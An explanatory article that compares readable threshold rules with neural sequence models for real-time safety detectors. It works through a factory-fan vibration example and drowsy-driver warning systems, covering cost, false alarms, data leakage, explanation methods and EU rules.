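# Interpretable models and sequence models for real-time safety detection: transparency, cost and finding the cause of a decision

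## How a real-time safety detector works, by threshold rule and by sequence model

A real-time safety detector is a device or program that monitors a stream of measurements and raises an alarm, or acts on its own, before a deadline. Cars use them to warn drowsy drivers, and an implanted defibrillator uses one to detect a lethal heart rhythm in time to correct it with a shock. Hospitals, airliners and companies that run AI chatbots also use such detectors, with measurements ranging from blood pressure to text.

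Engineers build real-time safety detectors in two main ways. A threshold rule raises an alarm when a named quantity, or a small combination of quantities, crosses a set limit, often for a set time. It is the simplest kind of interpretable model, meaning one whose whole calculation a person can read and check. Other interpretable models include short decision trees and points scores that a nurse adds up on paper. The alternative is a sequence model, a neural network that learns patterns over time from ordered measurements. A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit recorded examples. The LSTM, the CNN-RNN hybrid and the Transformer are common designs in safety work. Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, fall between the two families because they take little computation to run but are far too large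 for anyone to read as a whole.

The choice between a threshold rule and a sequence model affects how much computing the detector needs, how quickly it responds and how well an outsider can check it before use. It also affects attribution, which means tracing an alarm, or a missing alarm, to the input values and calculation step that produced it.

### The task

A detector bases each decision on a stretch of recent measurements, called a window. It can go wrong by missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of real dangers it catches.

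*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) treats hazard detection as an optimization problem. Its example is a vehicle that must keep checking that the area ahead is clear. The paper sets two limits in advance: L, the longest time the detector may take, and H, the highest acceptable probability of a miss. The best arrangement of classifiers is the one that meets both limits with the fewest false alarms. This treats a miss as a safety matter and a false alarm as a loss of quality, although false alarms have their own dangers. The paper cites the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Kegworth air crash as classic cases in which people acted on wrong information, or lacked or ignored the information that mattered.

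Running several detectors and sounding the alarm if any of them fires can bring misses under the cap. Adding a detector cannot increase misses or reduce false alarms. How much it reduces misses depends on how often the detectors miss the same hazards. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of hazards. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard 1% of the time. If they share a design and training recordings, fog that makes one miss a hazard will probably make the other miss it too, and the combined miss rate can be as high as 10%. Abdelzaher and colleagues therefore measure the error rates of every combination on representative data instead of multiplying the individual rates.

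### A rule with memory

Suppose a factory fan has a sensor bolted to one of its bearings. The sensor reports four numbers 100 times a second: the strength of the vibration in three directions, in millimeters per second, and the bearing's temperature. A healthy bearing vibrates at about 2 millimeters per second. The threshold rule uses only the horizontal vibration. It averages the last second of readings and shuts the fan off when that average has stayed above 7 millimeters per second for three seconds.

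The rule runs as a small program that performs about five operations per reading. It stores the last 100 readings and their sum. When a new reading arrives, it adds the new value, subtracts the oldest one and compares the sum with 700, which avoids a division. Depending on the result, it adds one to a counter or resets the counter to zero, and it fires when the counter reaches 300.

If the bearing fails and its vibration jumps from 2 to 12, the average takes half a second to pass 7, the timer runs for three more seconds, and the fan stops 3.5 seconds after the failure. If instead somebody drops a wrench on the housing, the sensor might read 40 for a fifth of a second. The average passes 7 but stays there for less than a second, because the burst soon leaves the window, so the timer resets and the fan keeps running.

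Rules like this take past readings into account. The average covers one second of history and the persistence timer covers three. A cumulative sum, which factory statisticians have used since the 1950s, can cover much more. Once a second it adds the difference between the average and a reference value, say 5, but never lets the total fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes, say, 60. A bearing that hovers at 6.8 would never trip the original rule, but it would add 1.8 to the cumulative sum every second and set off the alarm after 34 seconds. A bearing at 12 would set it off after nine seconds.

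These rules detect only the patterns that someone wrote into them. If failing bearings first rattle faintly in one direction and then slowly heat up, the rule will catch the failure only when the horizontal vibration climbs.

### What the three networks compute

A neural detector also ends in a threshold. Its last step produces a score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds a limit such as 0.8. Raising the limit to 0.9 reduces false alarms but increases misses, as would raising the rule's limit from 7 to 8 millimeters per second. The rule applies its limit to a physical quantity that a technician can check with a second instrument, whereas the neural detector's score is the output of a learned calculation and has no unit. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of danger. Abdelzaher and colleagues use a classifier's long-run error rates instead of relying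 on the confidence it reports for a single case.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the stream one step at a time and carries a state forward. Let each reading contain d numbers and let the layer have h units. The state consists of h stored values, the cell state c, together with the h outputs y of the previous step. At each new reading the layer does the following:

1. It joins the d new numbers to the h previous outputs.
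2. Four separate sets of weights each turn this list into h numbers. Three of the results are gates, with values between 0 and 1: the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o. The fourth, g, holds candidate values between −1 and 1.
3. It updates the cell state, c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g.
4. It computes the outputs, y = o × tanh(c(new)), where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

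A final weighted sum of the outputs gives the score. The third step is similar to the fan rule. If f stayed fixed at 0.99, a stored value would fade by half in 69 readings, or 0.7 seconds, and the cell would behave like a running average. At 0.999, the half-life would be about seven seconds. But f changes with every reading, so a rattle can make a cell store a value, and a later rise in temperature can act on what the cell has kept. Training determines all of this behavior, and the cells have no labels to show what each one tracks.

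In a CNN-RNN hybrid, the convolutional part (the CNN) slides short filters along the raw readings, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the readings from a few neighboring moments. The outputs are features, meaning quantities computed from raw data and given to a model. The recurrent part (the RNN, often an LSTM) then carries a state across the sequence of features. In video, the CNN processes each frame and the RNN links the frames. On the fan, 16 filters that each cover a tenth of a second could pick out short rattles, and the LSTM would then run ten times a second instead of a hundred.

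A basic Transformer takes the whole window and compares every moment with every other, instead of keeping a running summary. For each moment it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one moment's query with the keys of all the others to get a match score for each pair, then turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. The moment's new representation is the weighted average of the values. This operation, called attention, lets a rattle at the start of the window directly influence how the model represents a rise in temperature at the end, without hundreds of intermediate states between them.

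### What the arithmetic costs

An LSTM with d measurements and h units has four sets of weights, each linking d + h inputs to h outputs, so a step needs about 4h(d + h) multiplications. With the fan's four measurements and 64 units, that is 4 × 64 × 68 = 17,408 multiplications, compared with about five operations for the threshold rule.

For attention over n moments with m numbers per moment, the pairwise comparisons and the averaging together take about 2n²m multiplications. Computing the queries, keys, values and output takes another 4nm². A three-second window on the fan has 300 moments, so with m = 64 these come to 11.5 million and 4.9 million multiplications. Doubling the window to six seconds raises them to 46 million and 9.8 million. If each moment attends only to earlier ones, the program can store old keys and values, and a new reading then takes about 55,000 multiplications.

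| Detector on the fan | Decisions per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 100 | about 500 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 100 | 1.74 million |
| CNN-RNN hybrid, 16 filters and 64 units | 10 | 0.21 million |
| One attention layer, window recomputed each time | 10 | 164 million |
| One attention layer, old keys and values stored | 100 | 5.5 million |

The LSTM does about 3,500 times as much arithmetic as the rule, but how much this matters depends on the device. A small processor that manages 50 million multiplications a second would spend under 4% of its time on the LSTM, which would make no noticeable difference in a mains-powered fan. In a battery-powered implant, or on a chip already running near its limit, the extra arithmetic could be reason enough to choose the rule. Operation counts are also only a proxy for energy use and delay, which depend on memory traffic and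 hardware, so engineers have to measure both.

A cascade can reduce computation by screening everything with a simple detector and passing only the doubtful cases to a more demanding one. If the fan rule with a low limit passed on 2% of windows, the network would run a fiftieth as often as if it screened every window. The network can't catch anything the rule discards, so the rule's limit has to err toward passing on too many windows.

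Computing is only part of a detector's delay. The fan rule's arithmetic takes microseconds, but its timer takes more than three seconds. A network that recognized the start of a failure within one second would need far more computation but would still stop the fan sooner.

Tail latency, the delay of the slowest decisions, such as the slowest one in a hundred, can undermine real-time detection. A detector on a shared computer might answer in 5 milliseconds on average but take 400 in one case out of a hundred. At ten decisions a second, it would be late about once every ten seconds. Late decisions may also cluster during an emergency if many sensors report at once. Much of the tail latency comes from queues, shared memory and network links, and not necessarily from the model, since an LSTM performs the same number of operations at every step.

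Abdelzaher and colleagues handle this by giving each classifier a typical and a worst-case running time. Their scheduler starts with the sequence that would produce the fewest false alarms at typical speed and sets a trigger time for each stage. If a classifier has not finished by its trigger time, the system switches to an "escape set", a group of classifiers that can still satisfy the cap on misses before the deadline even if they all run at their slowest. Switching can increase false alarms, but the system still meets the deadline and the cap on misses. The heavy computation is done in advance for every combination of classifiers, which takes around 20 minutes for 20 classifiers on one laptop core.

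### Why good detectors raise mostly false alarms

Because dangers are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the fan is in danger during 1 hour of every 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of the dangerous hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 hours, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous hours and raises false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 safe hours. Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%.

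The share of alarms that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)a), where p is the share of hours that are dangerous, s is the sensitivity and a is the false-alarm rate. If danger comes in 1 hour of 1,000 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, only 9% of alarms would be real even with a sensitivity of 100%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. If danger came in 1 hour of 10,000 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real.

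The arithmetic applies to both rules and networks, and it shows why plain accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. A detector that never fires is right in 99.9% of hours, while the one above, which catches nine dangers in ten, is right in 99.0%.

Limiting false alarms to 1% of hours is already a demanding target. At 100 decisions a second, it allows only one false alarm in 36 million decisions. Designers use persistence timers largely to meet such targets, and often apply one to a neural model's score as well.

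Published error rates can also be too low because of leakage, which occurs when related data appear in both the training set and the test set. Data streams are prone to leakage because two three-second windows that start one reading apart share 299 of their 300 readings, so splitting windows at random puts near-copies in both sets. Even without overlap, recordings from the same bearing may end up in both sets, and a network with more than 17,000 adjustable weights can learn the quirks of that bearing instead of the signs of failure. Splitting the data by machine, patient or driver prevents this, because the test then contains only individuals absent from the training data. A rule with two adjustable numbers can memorize far less, but tuning its limit on the test data is also leakage.

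Test results can mislead even when the training and test data are kept separate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a chest x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of equipment rather than the patient's lungs.

### Tracing a decision, and what tracing leaves out

When the fan stops, the rule's log shows every step that led to the stop. For example, it may record that the average exceeded 7 from 14:02:10 to 14:02:13, the counter reached 300, and the relay opened. If the fan fails to stop, the log also shows why. The average may have peaked at 6.9, or it may have dipped for an instant and reset the timer.

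If an LSTM's inputs and weights were stored, an engineer can also replay all 17,408 multiplications of any step and get the same score. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the replay, because a value of 0.62 in cell 41 has no meaning agreed on in advance. Developers therefore use post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains the decision after it is made. A typical explanation ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to the alarm, such as horizontal vibration most and temperature somewhat less.

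*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sharply distinguishes interpretable models from post-hoc explanation methods. In an interpretable model, the calculation itself is the explanation. Post-hoc methods approximate an existing model and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Neither approach identifies what caused the event itself. The rule's log shows that the measured average crossed 7, but not whether the cause was a worn bearing, a loose bolt or a faulty sensor. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and she returned to this distinction in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) with the example of criminal records. Past offenses help predict future ones, and a model that uses them can be perfectly readable, but the past offenses do not cause the future ones. Knowing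 which input triggered a decision still narrows the search for the cause. If one horizontal reading stopped the fan, an investigator knows which sensor to test first.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret.

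Part of her argument is that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. On the fan, vibration and temperature rise together when a bearing fails, so an explanation based on temperature could mimic most of the alarms of a network that used only vibration. That explanation would send the repair crew to the wrong part.

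Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have since proved a general limit of this kind. They define the complexity of a task as the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. Apart from small terms, a measure of a system's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation of the system must be at least as large as this complexity. In a complex environment, a system that performs well therefore cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. This matters more for chatbots than for alarms, because a single alarm decision has only two possible outputs and a very short program can print either one, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

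Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Rudin dismisses post-hoc methods too quickly. They say that methods that use a network's internals can be tested, and that some pass. In one test of techniques that highlight the important parts of an image, Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. They add that a partial explanation is often enough to expose a fault. This is a fair point about debugging, where a highlighted region can reveal that a network relies on a printed label even if the rest of its reasoning stays unexplained. An accident investigator, however, has to explain one particular decision, and a method that is usually faithful may have failed on that one.

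*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews work showing that models with nearly identical accuracy can yield contradictory explanations, with the same feature pushing toward an alarm in one model and away from it in another. Even a faithful explanation of a network therefore describes only one training run, and a second run might have produced a different explanation.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

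Rudin's most criticized claim is that no general trade-off exists between accuracy and interpretability. She writes that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida.

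The algorithm that builds such rule lists searches for the model that minimizes the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This search is computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build. Billa and colleagues ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that enforce small size took significantly longer to train. For a detector, this extra work is done before deployment, and the finished rule still runs in a handful of operations.

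Rudin argues that an accurate simple model is likely to exist when data are limited and uncertain. In those conditions, the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict about as well as the best one, is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. Crook and colleagues object that both steps are assumptions, since the set may be small in a given domain and a large set may contain no readable model. Proving that a simple model exists also doesn't help anyone find it on time. They propose adding development time to the trade-off as a third quantity and ask for a comparison in which both camps get the same budget.

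Their strongest point is about features that nobody can write down. People recognize a face or a spoken word without effort, yet decades of hand-built features for images and language performed worse than the features networks learned for themselves. Rudin had already granted part of this, writing in an appendix that the choice of algorithm does matter for raw data such as pixels and sound files. For computer vision she favors networks with readable parts, such as one that classifies a bird by comparing its head and feathers with stored examples.

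The benchmarks support a weaker form of her claim. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models, which sum one readable curve per feature, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Stronger competitors have appeared since then. *TabArena* (2025) is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 prediction tasks on tabular data, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports its standings as of late October 2026. Tuned versions of the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, won 41% of their comparisons with other methods. Tuned random forests, a classic tree ensemble, won 33%, and CatBoost, a stronger ensemble, won 59%. TabAbax, a Transformer trained in advance on synthetic tables, won 83%, and ten methods ranked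 above it. Win rates don't measure the size of each win, which can be slight on noisy data. Still, the standings are evidence against the claim that complex models bring nothing on tabular data. None of these results tests a detector on a live stream with a deadline.

Theory helps predict when an interpretable model should be less accurate. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the set of models a learning algorithm can choose from. If the restricted set contains a model about as good as the best outside it, the restriction does not reduce accuracy and may even improve it, because a smaller set leaves less room to fit noise in the data. Otherwise, accuracy falls. A rule with one threshold is about as small as a model gets, and Rudin and five colleagues accept in their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that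 very small models almost always lose some accuracy, though they deny that interpretability in general reduces it.

In her 2025 paper, Rudin limits the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where identical inputs can lead to different results. Noise makes complex models generalize badly and makes many models, including some simple ones, perform about equally well. She accepts that neural networks dominate in problems without such noise, like recognizing a chair in a photograph.

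A safety detector often has to solve two kinds of problem. Whether a driver's eyelids are closed in a given video frame has a definite answer, and a network that learns from pixels is well suited to finding it. Whether that driver will drift out of the lane in the next minute is uncertain even with perfect measurements of the eyelids, so a readable rule has a much better chance of performing as well as a network on that problem.

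## Drowsy-driver warnings in cars

No sensor measures sleepiness directly, so a drowsiness warning system estimates it from the driver's face or how the driver handles the car. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the requirements for these warnings in new vehicles, lists driver fatigue as a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the European Union.

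Carmakers first detected drowsiness from how the car was being driven. Volvo's 2007 system used a forward-facing camera to check how steadily the car held its lane, according to *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the British vehicle standards agency. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with a system that analyzes steering movements together with more than 70 other parameters, including crosswinds and road smoothness. Cars with a camera pointed at the driver have been on sale since at least 2018.

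### Signals from the car and from the eyes

A drowsy driver tends to make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones. The car also wanders more within its lane. A common measure of this wandering is the standard deviation of lane position, √(Σ(x − x̄)² / n), where x is each measured position relative to the lane's center, x̄ is the average position and n is the number of measurements. A car that swings smoothly between 10 centimeters left and right of center has a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, and one that swings three times as far has a standard deviation of about 21.

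These signals need no extra sensor, because the car's electronic stability control already includes a steering-angle sensor, and they take as little computation as the fan rule in the previous section. But side winds and bumpy roads also change how people steer, and city driving involves so much turning that the pattern disappears. Steering data also can't be used to assess the driver when an assistance system is steering.

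A camera gives more direct evidence. The eye aspect ratio, or EAR, measures how far open an eye is from six landmarks on its outline. Landmarks p1 and p4 are the corners of the eye, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie below them on the lower lid:

EAR = (‖p2 − p6‖ + ‖p3 − p5‖) / (2 × ‖p1 − p4‖)

The double bars stand for the distance between two points. If an eye is 30 pixels wide in the image and its lids are 9 pixels apart at both places, the EAR is 18/60, or 0.30. When the gaps shrink to 3 pixels, the EAR falls to 0.10. If the driver leans back from the camera, the eye's height and width in the image shrink together, so the ratio stays about the same.

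A threshold on the EAR classifies the eyes as open or closed in each video frame. Blink duration is the number of consecutive closed frames divided by the frame rate. PERCLOS (percentage of eye closure) is the share of a longer period during which the eyes are closed.

### A PERCLOS alarm from frame counts

A camera that records 30 frames per second captures 1,800 frames in a one-minute window. A frame counts as closed when its EAR is below 0.21. With an illustrative PERCLOS limit of 12%, the alarm sounds once 216 of the 1,800 frames are closed.

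An alert driver who blinks 15 times in the minute, for six frames each time, produces 90 closed frames and a PERCLOS of 5%. An hour later the same driver still blinks 15 times, but each blink lasts ten frames, and the eyes also close twice for 1.2 seconds each. The blinks account for 150 closed frames and the two long closures for another 72. The total of 222 gives a PERCLOS of 12.3%, which sets off the alarm.

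Anyone with the log can find out why the alarm sounded. Without the two long closures, the count would have been 150, or 8.3%, and the alarm would not have sounded. With the long closures but the earlier, shorter blinks, the count would have been 162, which is also too low, so the alarm depended on both the long closures and the longer blinks.

The count reacts slowly when a driver suddenly falls asleep. If the alert driver with 90 closed frames does so, the count needs another 126 frames to reach the limit. That takes at least 4.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 117 meters. A timer on a single closure reacts faster. Deans and colleagues describe an add-on device, the RVS-350, that normally sounds when the eyes have been closed for more than two seconds, or 60 frames at this frame rate. It waits four to seven seconds if the driver was talking or moving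 a lot just before. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from the European program that gives new cars their safety ratings, classifies a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep.

### The neural network in front of the rule

The PERCLOS rule starts from six points on the eye, which software first has to find. Research systems often use MediaPipe Face Mesh, a neural network from Google that places 468 landmarks on a face. Deans and colleagues report that commercial camera systems also use machine learning to interpret their images. Engineers can therefore trace a warning back only as far as the landmarks.

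This makes the cause of a warning harder to trace, because a logged EAR of 0.19 could mean either that the lid dropped or that the network put the lid in the wrong place. On the 30-pixel-wide eye, an error of one pixel in each of the two gaps shifts the EAR by 0.033, enough for a half-open eye to be measured as closed. A saved image would show which happened, but the EU regulation allows a drowsiness system to record and retain continuously only the data it needs to function, so a manufacturer has little scope to keep video for a later investigation. Some failures are predictable. The maker of the RVS-350 warns that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

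Eyes also differ from person to person. For full marks, Euro NCAP expects a driver-monitoring system to work for drivers whose lids are 6 to 12 millimeters apart when they are awake. On an eye 30 millimeters wide, a gap of 12 millimeters gives an EAR of at most 0.40, and a gap of 6 gives at most 0.20. A fixed limit of 0.21 would therefore always classify the eye with the smaller gap as closed.

One remedy is to set a separate limit for each driver. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) had each person sit with their eyes open for five seconds, then set that person's limit at 75% of their average EAR. The driver at 0.40 would get a limit of 0.30, and the driver at 0.20 would get 0.15. They compared this method with a fixed limit and with a CNN that classifies 64-by-64-pixel images of the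 eye.

The fixed limit classified 91.7% of eyes correctly, the personal limit 93.2% and the CNN 99.1%. The personal limit helped mostly with open eyes, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 98.9%. If those figures come from the same images as the totals, accuracy on closed eyes must have fallen from 95% to around 86%. The personal limit would then cause fewer false alarms but miss more closures, and changing the percentage used in calibration would shift that balance.

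The CNN's large lead may be inflated by leakage, because Ersoy and colleagues split their images 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets but do not say whether they kept each person's images in one set. The test also covers only whether an eye is open, a task that suits a CNN. A CNN that labels each frame open or closed can feed the same PERCLOS rule, so the alarm logic stays as readable as before.

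### What a sequence model can add

PERCLOS uses only the eyelids and does not account for the order of events. A minute with many ordinary blinks can have the same score as one with a few long closures. A CNN-LSTM uses the whole face and tracks order, so it can learn that a yawn, a slower blink and a sinking head are stronger evidence of drowsiness together than separately. A video Transformer applies attention to small blocks of the recording, each spanning several frames, so it can relate a nod at the start of a clip to an eye closure at the end.

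Xie and Xiao (2026), in *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection*, measured how much each part of their fatigue detector adds to its accuracy. A CNN processes every frame, and once a second a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads a clip both forward and backward, processes the last 30 frames. A weighted average then smooths the results over 5 to 30 seconds, with a longer period when the network's confidence is lower. They tested the system on NTHU-DDD, a widely used collection of driver videos from Taiwan, with different people in the training and test sets. The CNN alone reached 83.2% accuracy. An attention module for the important regions of the face added 1.3 percentage points, the BiLSTM 4.0 and the adjustable smoothing 3.3, bringing accuracy to 91.8%.

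Learned patterns over time helped, and so did a rule for how long to wait. However, when Xie and Xiao trained on one collection of videos and tested on another, accuracy fell by 12.8 points on average. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They report an F1 score of 91.2% for NTHU-DDD, but the F1 score calculated from their reported precision and sensitivity is 88.6%.

The system needs about 328 million operations per pass and runs at 38 to 45 frames per second on a small embedded computer in its 30-watt mode, which is fast enough for live video. A PERCLOS count needs far fewer operations, but it cannot run until another network has found the eyes. Most of the computing in a camera system goes into processing the images, and adding a sequence model once the eye measurements exist takes little more. An LSTM with 64 units and four inputs per frame, the same dimensions as the one on the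 fan, needs 17,408 multiplications per frame. A one-second clip needs about 522,000, less than 0.2% of one pass through Xie and Xiao's network.

Smoothing delays the warning far more than computing does. The BiLSTM's ten repeated passes, which estimate its uncertainty, take about 42 milliseconds, while the smoothing period for drowsy drivers averaged 19.2 seconds. A PERCLOS window also delays the warning, because both designs wait to avoid false alarms.

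### Eighty-one studies and their doubts

Published scores for learned detectors are very high. *Drowsiness Detection in Drivers* (Fonseca and Ferreira, 2025) reviewed 81 deep-learning studies: 35 used CNNs, 16 used recurrent networks such as LSTMs, 12 used hybrids and 6 used Transformers. Median accuracy was 0.952 among the 77 studies that reported it, and median sensitivity was 0.953.

The review covers only deep-learning studies, so it cannot show that the networks beat simpler models. It also gives several reasons to distrust the reported scores. Sixty-three studies tested their models only in simulated conditions. The 15 studies with road data had higher median accuracy, but Fonseca and Ferreira suspect that poor road results may go unpublished. In the few studies that tested the same model in both settings, performance usually fell on the road. Many datasets came largely from young local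 volunteers, often students, and many studies did not report how their data were distributed across participants.

The labels are also a problem. Some studies divided a long drive into blocks and assumed the driver was drowsy in the later ones. A network could score well on such data by detecting anything that changes over a session, such as the light or the driver's posture. Other studies used human raters but rarely reported how often the raters agreed.

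Only 34 of the 81 studies discussed computing requirements. Few reported false alarms separately from misses, so it is hard to tell from a median accuracy above 95% what a driver would experience. Xie and Xiao, who do report both, used adjustable smoothing to cut the false-alarm rate during alert driving from 12.8% to 8.3%, with 17.6% of drowsy cases missed. If the system can give one false alarm in every ten seconds of alert driving, 8.3% comes to about 30 an hour, enough that drivers would probably switch it off.

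### Testing on drivers the model has never seen

In *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested models only on people absent from the training data. They used 65,929 frames of four drivers from the NTHU-DDD dataset. They trained each model on three drivers and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every driver.

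Drowsiness detectors can score much higher when the same people appear in both the training and test data. Ajayi and colleagues cite an earlier system, based on brain signals and eye tracking, that scored 99.9% when training and test data came from the same session, 88.7% across sessions and 78.2% across people. They also describe a video Transformer that reached 96.2% on NTHU-DDD without an explicit separation of drivers between training and test data.

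Their own models classified windows of 10, 20 or 30 frames (up to one second) as drowsy or alert. The models received four numbers per frame: the EAR, its average over the last five frames, its change since the previous frame, and a flag for an EAR below 0.21. The logistic regression model computed one weighted sum of all the inputs and turned it into a probability. The random forest combined 300 decision trees. An LSTM and a BiLSTM, each with 64 units, read the frames in order.

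In the table, accuracy is the share of windows classified correctly. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random drowsy window a higher score than a random alert one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last row is a baseline that labels every window drowsy. Ajayi and colleagues report its accuracy, and its F1 is calculated from each driver's share of drowsy windows.

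| Model | Frames | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 0.576 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Logistic regression | 30 | 0.574 | 0.578 | 0.647 |
| Random forest | 30 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| LSTM | 10 | 0.535 | 0.592 | 0.628 |
| LSTM | 20 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.628 |
| LSTM | 30 | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.643 |
| BiLSTM | 30 | 0.504 | 0.554 | 0.645 |
| Always "drowsy" | any | 0.530 | about 0.69 | 0.500 |

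Among the trained models, logistic regression had the highest accuracy and the random forest had the highest F1. The LSTMs did no better on either measure. Repeating their 30-frame runs with three different random starting points barely changed their accuracy, so an unlucky start does not explain the result.

However, all the scores are poor. The random forest's accuracy was less than three percentage points higher than the constant answer's, and it did worse than the constant answer on two of the four drivers. The constant answer had a higher F1 score than every trained model. The forest also raised false alarms in 55% of the windows in which the driver was alert. No model in this table is good enough for a warning system, and a ranking of models that all nearly fail is weak evidence about which family is better.

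The gaps between the models are also small compared with the differences between drivers. The accuracy of logistic regression varied across drivers with a standard deviation of more than 0.07, so its lead of 0.007 over the 20-frame LSTM could easily vanish with a fifth driver. In training, logistic regression and the forest gave drowsy and alert examples equal total weight, while the LSTMs used the unweighted data, which had more drowsy frames than alert ones. This imbalance can push a network's scores upward and reduce its accuracy at a fixed cutoff. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, and the 30-frame LSTM and logistic regression have practically the same AUROC.

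Ajayi and colleagues' clearest finding is that a longer window helped the random forest much more than extra features did. With the EAR of a single frame, the model's AUROC was 0.532, hardly better than guessing. Adding the three other features raised it to 0.561. Thirty frames of EAR values alone gave 0.624, and thirty frames with all four features gave 0.626. It makes sense that the extra features added little to the longer window, because they are calculated from the EAR, and 30 EAR values in a row already contain nearly all the same information.

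Even the longest window lasts only one second, which is too short to contain a 1.2-second eye closure, and PERCLOS windows often last a minute or more. The study also labeled each frame according to whether its recording belonged to the drowsy or alert group, so a window from a drowsy recording counts as drowsy even if the driver's eyes happen to be wide open. No model could recognize such a window from the eyelids alone. The study tested neither a PERCLOS rule nor an LSTM over a full minute, so it does not provide the comparison a car designer would want.

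Xie and Xiao's 91.8% on the same collection of videos does not directly contradict Ajayi and colleagues' result, because their network used the whole face, learned from many more people, and had up to 30 seconds of results. Together, the two studies suggest that the model's input and the length of time it covers matter more than whether the model is an LSTM. Ajayi and colleagues show that an LSTM is not automatically better on a few hand-made features, and that drivers differ greatly. The random forest's sensitivity ranged from 56% for one driver to 94% for another.

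### What European law demands

Regulation 2021/1341 covers cars, vans, trucks and buses that can exceed 70 kilometers per hour. It has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The warning system must alert the driver at level 8 or above on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and may do so at level 7. People rate themselves on this scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9, and level 8 means sleepy, with some effort to stay awake.

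The manufacturer runs the test with at least ten people, on a road or in a simulator. The participants rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A miss occurs, roughly, when a person reaches level 8 without a warning and the next rating confirms it. The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or above 35% on an open road. It can also pass if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. The European Commission prefers this second option because it guards against systems that work well only for some drivers.

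A system can pass at 40% while missing more than half of all drowsy episodes. The Commission justifies this threshold on the grounds that drowsiness is measured indirectly, people differ and the technology is immature. China's recommended standard, in force since 2023, requires at least 95%, but it tests whether the system recognizes the behavior of a robot in a parked vehicle that closes its eyes, yawns, smokes, holds a phone or tilts its head. As with Ersoy and colleagues' eye images, these visible acts are much easier to detect than drowsiness itself.

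The European regulation defines a false positive and requires manufacturers to avoid or minimize errors, but it sets no limit on false alarms. A device that beeped every five minutes, whether or not the driver was drowsy, would have a sensitivity of 100%. The calculation includes only participants with at least one correct warning or one miss, so it leaves out people who stay alert throughout the test, along with any false alarms they heard.

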